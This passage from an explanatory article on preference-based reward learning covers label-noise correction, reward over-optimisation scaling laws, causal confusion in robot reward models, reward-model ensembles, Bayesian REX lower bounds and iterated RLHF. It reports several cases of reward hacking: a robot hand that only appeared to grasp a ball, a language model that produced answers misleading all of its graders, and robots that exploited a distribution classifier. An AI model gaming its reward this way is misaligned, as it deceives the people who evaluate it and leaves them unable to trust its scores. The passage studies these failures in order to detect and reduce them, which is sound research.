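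The reward model then trains with a corrected penalty. Let ℓ₁ be the usual penalty if the answer is good and ℓ₀ the penalty if it is bad. For a recorded verdict of "good", the corrected penalty is

[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and a similar formula covers "bad". If μ and ν are right, the errors cancel on average, and the expected penalty is the same as with clean labels. But the correction also magnifies chance variation. If both error rates are 40%, the penalty becomes 3ℓ₁ − 2ℓ₀, so a single verdict has a very large influence. This matters little when there are thousands of verdicts, but could be a serious problem with a hundred.

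The experiments used three public data sets. The researchers kept 5% of the training verdicts clean and added simulated errors to the rest, at a rate that varied from answer to answer. The table shows how much of the variation in the clean test verdicts each reward model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
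|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best other method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best other method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

*CleanRM* did best on all three, but clean labels did not guarantee a large advantage. Among the other methods, the best one that used clean labels and the best one that did not performed almost equally well. The simulated errors were independent given the answer, so the test does not cover misconceptions that experts share with ordinary judges.

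For a data set of 20,000 verdicts, 5% is 1,000 clean labels, which may be more than an early project's whole budget. For 200 verdicts, it is only 10, far too few to learn how error rates vary between answers. Even a single overall error rate of 20%, estimated from 10 labels, would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Fifty clean labels would reduce this to 6 points. A single rate is therefore the most that a small project could expect to estimate, and in these tests using one gave only a quarter to a little over half of *CleanRM*'s improvement.

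## How can one tell whether the learned reward is good enough?

A reward model can fit every label and still train a bad agent. Suppose the delivery robot's reward model takes both mud and trees as inputs, and on the original map trees stand over every muddy square and nowhere else. A penalty of 3 for each tree then ranks all six pairs of routes correctly, just as a penalty of 3 for each muddy square does, and more comparisons on that map cannot distinguish the two penalties. On a new map, the robot must choose between a clean route of 6 steps under four trees and a route of 5 steps across an open field with three muddy squares. The true returns are −6 and −14. The model that penalises trees gives them −18 and −5, so the robot drives through the mud.

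Training makes such errors matter more, because the agent searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates 1% of behaviours. A test on 50 random pairs contains 100 behaviours and has a 37% chance of including no overrated ones. But an agent that tries 1,000 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score will almost certainly keep an overrated one.

### When more training makes the agent worse

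In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

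They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 at n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

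best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gains and β how soon they disappear. By these formulas, the whole gain is lost at 4 times the peak's divergence with best-of-n and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, that is a long way off. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would take about five million answers per prompt to lose the gain. Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake, because the divergence keeps growing as training continues.

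Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. If the error is normally distributed and varies as much as the true reward, half of the predicted gain is real, and further optimisation still helps on average. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every labelled pair, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

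More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though no simple formula described the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That threshold applies to the GPT-3 models of the time; in Tao and colleagues' 2025 experiments, reward models improved a great deal between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula fits these methods too.

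### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. This peak score followed a + b√(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation between ten reward models, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0%), so the evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

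Their theory explains why growth is slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, only some of which are relevant to a new prompt, and the learner can do no better than pick the best relevant one. Suppose one answer in ten is relevant and the rewards follow a bell curve. With 100 comparisons, the learner has at most 20 relevant answers, and the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.7 with 1,000 comparisons and about 3.4 with 10,000.

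Under the same theory, the divergence should grow roughly as the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, n can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a project that doubles its labels can choose among about twice as many answers. The theory does not give the starting value of n, because nobody knows what share of the answers is relevant.

The lower end of this curve is a poor guide to the gain a small project can expect. Aouad and colleagues collected 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest data set covered only two prompts, and they trained on it in a single pass. They also found the best n using the gold scores, which a project with only human judges does not have.

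### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

The tree example is a case of causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour without causing it. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They added different amounts of random action to an expert agent, as in D-REX, and labelled every pair of runs according to the true reward. They tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained an agent on it.

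The table shows the results for the smallest and largest data sets, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy, 780 comparisons | Success | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 94% | 4% | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89% | 6% | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 87% | 0% | 93% | 1% | 97% |

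With the largest data set, each reward model gave a higher score to the failing agent trained on it than to the agent trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. The failures therefore came from the learned rewards, not from the training of the agents.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement had been slightly more common in good runs. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned that the spoon should move towards the back of the head. That is right until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the robot kept going. Removing irrelevant features helped the reaching robot a great deal, but it did not fix the feeding mistake, which involved a feature that does matter.

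A few wrong labels made the problem worse. When a simulated judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the agents did far worse.

Accuracy is an imperfect guide for language models too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily train better language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark Melikidze and colleagues used, found that a low score is a rough sign of poor training results, but that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good language models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model from the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Anyone who downloads a highly ranked reward model should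 therefore still test it on their own prompts and their own model's answers.

### What 50 test comparisons can show

A small test set cannot even measure accuracy well. If a reward model predicts a share a of n independent test answers correctly, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

If a reward model's measured accuracy is 80% on 50 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, giving a range of 69% to 91%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 comparisons. Even a perfect score on 50 comparisons is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

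Wrong labels in the test set blur the result further. If judges err at random with probability e, a model with true accuracy t will have a measured accuracy of

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

At an error rate of e = 20%, a perfect model scores about 80%, and the measured range of 69% to 91% corresponds to a true accuracy of 82% to 100%. The error rate is also uncertain. The earlier estimate from 50 repeated pairs was 11% to 19%, so a measured 80% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 88% to 98%.

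These intervals also assume that the test pairs are independent, but pairs drawn from the same recordings are not. A developer should hold out whole recordings, as Tien and colleagues did, but this leaves few pairs when there are few recordings. Holding out 3 of 12 recordings, for example, leaves 36 pairs for training and only 3 for testing.

Comparing the training and test scores still helps to decide what to collect. If the model fits its training labels well but does clearly worse on the test, it needs more comparisons from more varied recordings, or stronger regularisation. If it cannot fit even the training labels, and the judges' error rate doesn't explain why, a relevant feature is probably missing, and the remedy is to add a sensor or feature. When Tien and colleagues left the food's position out of the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97% to 4%.

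High scores on both sets show only that the model works on behaviour like the recordings. A team with 50 answers available for testing would learn more by using most of them to evaluate the trained agent's behaviour.

### Do several reward models agree?

Checking whether an ensemble of reward models agrees needs no new labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five and tried two cautious ways to combine their scores. One takes the lowest score. The other takes

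average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five models score one answer at 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all of them score a second answer at 4.5. The first answer has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance lowers the first answer to 3 and leaves the second at 4.5, so the second wins. The second also wins if each answer is judged by its lowest score.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, even with 25% of the labels wrong, while the plain average did not. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to do the same, which noticeably lowered performance.

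Later experiments were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found that ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models graded answers to school mathematics problems. Training was smoother than with one grader, but eventually the group's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model being trained had found answers that misled all the graders.

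Models trained on the same data, and often from the same pretrained network, can make the same mistakes. If five models had all learned to penalise trees, they would all score the muddy field as the better route.

Disagreement between the reward models is therefore more informative than agreement. The developer can score the trained agent's runs with every model and check whether the models' scores differ more on these runs than on held-out recordings. If they differ much more, the agent has reached behaviour that the labels do not cover, and the next comparisons should pair the runs the models disagree on with familiar ones.

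### A cautious estimate of performance

Bayesian REX, which samples many plausible rewards from a ranking, makes this check more systematic. The developer runs the trained agent several times and averages its feature totals. Multiplying these averages by each set of sampled weights gives a range of possible returns, and the 5th percentile serves as a lower bound.

On the second delivery map, the clean route counts as 8 steps and the muddy one as 4 + w, where w could be anything from 2.5 to 5. The muddy route's average return is −7.75, better than the clean route's −8, but its lower bound is −8.88. A cautious designer would choose the clean route or ask for another comparison. The true value of w is 3, which makes the muddy route better, so a low bound can also be a false alarm.

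Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on Atari games. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, higher than any of four partly trained agents, because the learned reward favoured long games. But its poor performance was clear from its lower bound, which was −1,557, compared with 7.9 for the weakest of the four. The result in Breakout was more complicated. There, the researchers also added two games to the 12 original recordings, ranking one by the agent trained on the learned reward above them and one in which an agent did nothing below them, then repeated the calculation.

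| Behaviour in Breakout | True score | Average before | Bound before | Average after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Agent trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the two recordings were added, the best agent's bound was far below that of doing nothing. The original recordings scored at most 32, so none showed play like that agent's. A low bound means that the labels are not enough to tell whether the behaviour is good, and in this case adding two recordings was enough.

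It is useful to compare the trained agent's bound with that of a recording of known quality, because zero does not separate good performance from bad. In Enduro, the method ranked four styles of human play in a sensible order, but even a good human player had a bound of −113. If the agent's bound is below that of a mediocre recording, the developer should have a judge rank one of the agent's runs among the existing runs.

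The 95% confidence also depends on the list of features. If the delivery robot's list contained both trees and mud, some sampled rewards would penalize trees and others mud, so the muddy field would have a low bound. If the list contained only trees, every sampled reward would wrongly ignore mud, and the bound would be too high.

### Judging what the agent does

The most direct check is to show a judge the trained agent's runs beside runs from an earlier stage of training, without saying which is which. If the two are equally good, the judge will prefer the later runs in at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons about 2% of the time. If the later runs are always better and the judge errs 20% of the time, the judge will prefer them in at least 15 comparisons about 80% of the time. Twenty comparisons are therefore enough to detect a large improvement or a collapse, but not a small change.

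A small number of test runs will also miss rare failures. Twenty runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 14%. The judge can also assess only what the video shows. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand, trained by human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. In that case, a second camera angle would help more than further comparisons of the same view.

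When the judge rejects behaviour that the reward model rates highly, those comparisons are training data the model was missing. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much such comparisons help. In each of four rounds, a simulated judge compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the latest language model, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model. Heavy optimisation pushed the true score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Some over-optimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

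Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, but that also gave the last reward model four times as much data. Using only the newest 1,000 labels still prevented the collapse, which suggests that the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. Restarting training from the original language model each round was most reliable. When training continued from an over-optimised model, a better reward often did not repair it.

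New comparisons do not always help. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest agent, labelled them against one another and against the older runs, and updated both the reward model and the agent. Test error was very low, but the agent still performed poorly. Continuing from the existing agent each time may have contributed, given what Wolf and colleagues found. If several rounds of this kind bring no improvement, the developer should look for a missing feature before buying more labels. The scratching robot improved greatly once its reward model received a signal that a scratch had taken place, which the model had not learned to infer from positions and forces.

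### When to stop training

Stopping early limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. A developer can't use either method to find where true performance peaks, or find it from the learned reward, which keeps rising after true performance starts to fall. The practical way to find the peak is to save the agent at intervals and have a judge compare the saved versions. If the best version is barely better than the starting point, the reward model needs more comparisons from the versions just after the peak, where the model's score and the judge's opinion begin to diverge.

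Staying close to the starting behaviour suits language models, which are competent before the training starts. It doesn't help a robot that begins with random behaviour, which isn't worth preserving. Tien and colleagues instead penalised their robots for leaving the range of the labelled recordings, as detected by a classifier. The robots found ways to exploit the classifier too, and performed even worse.
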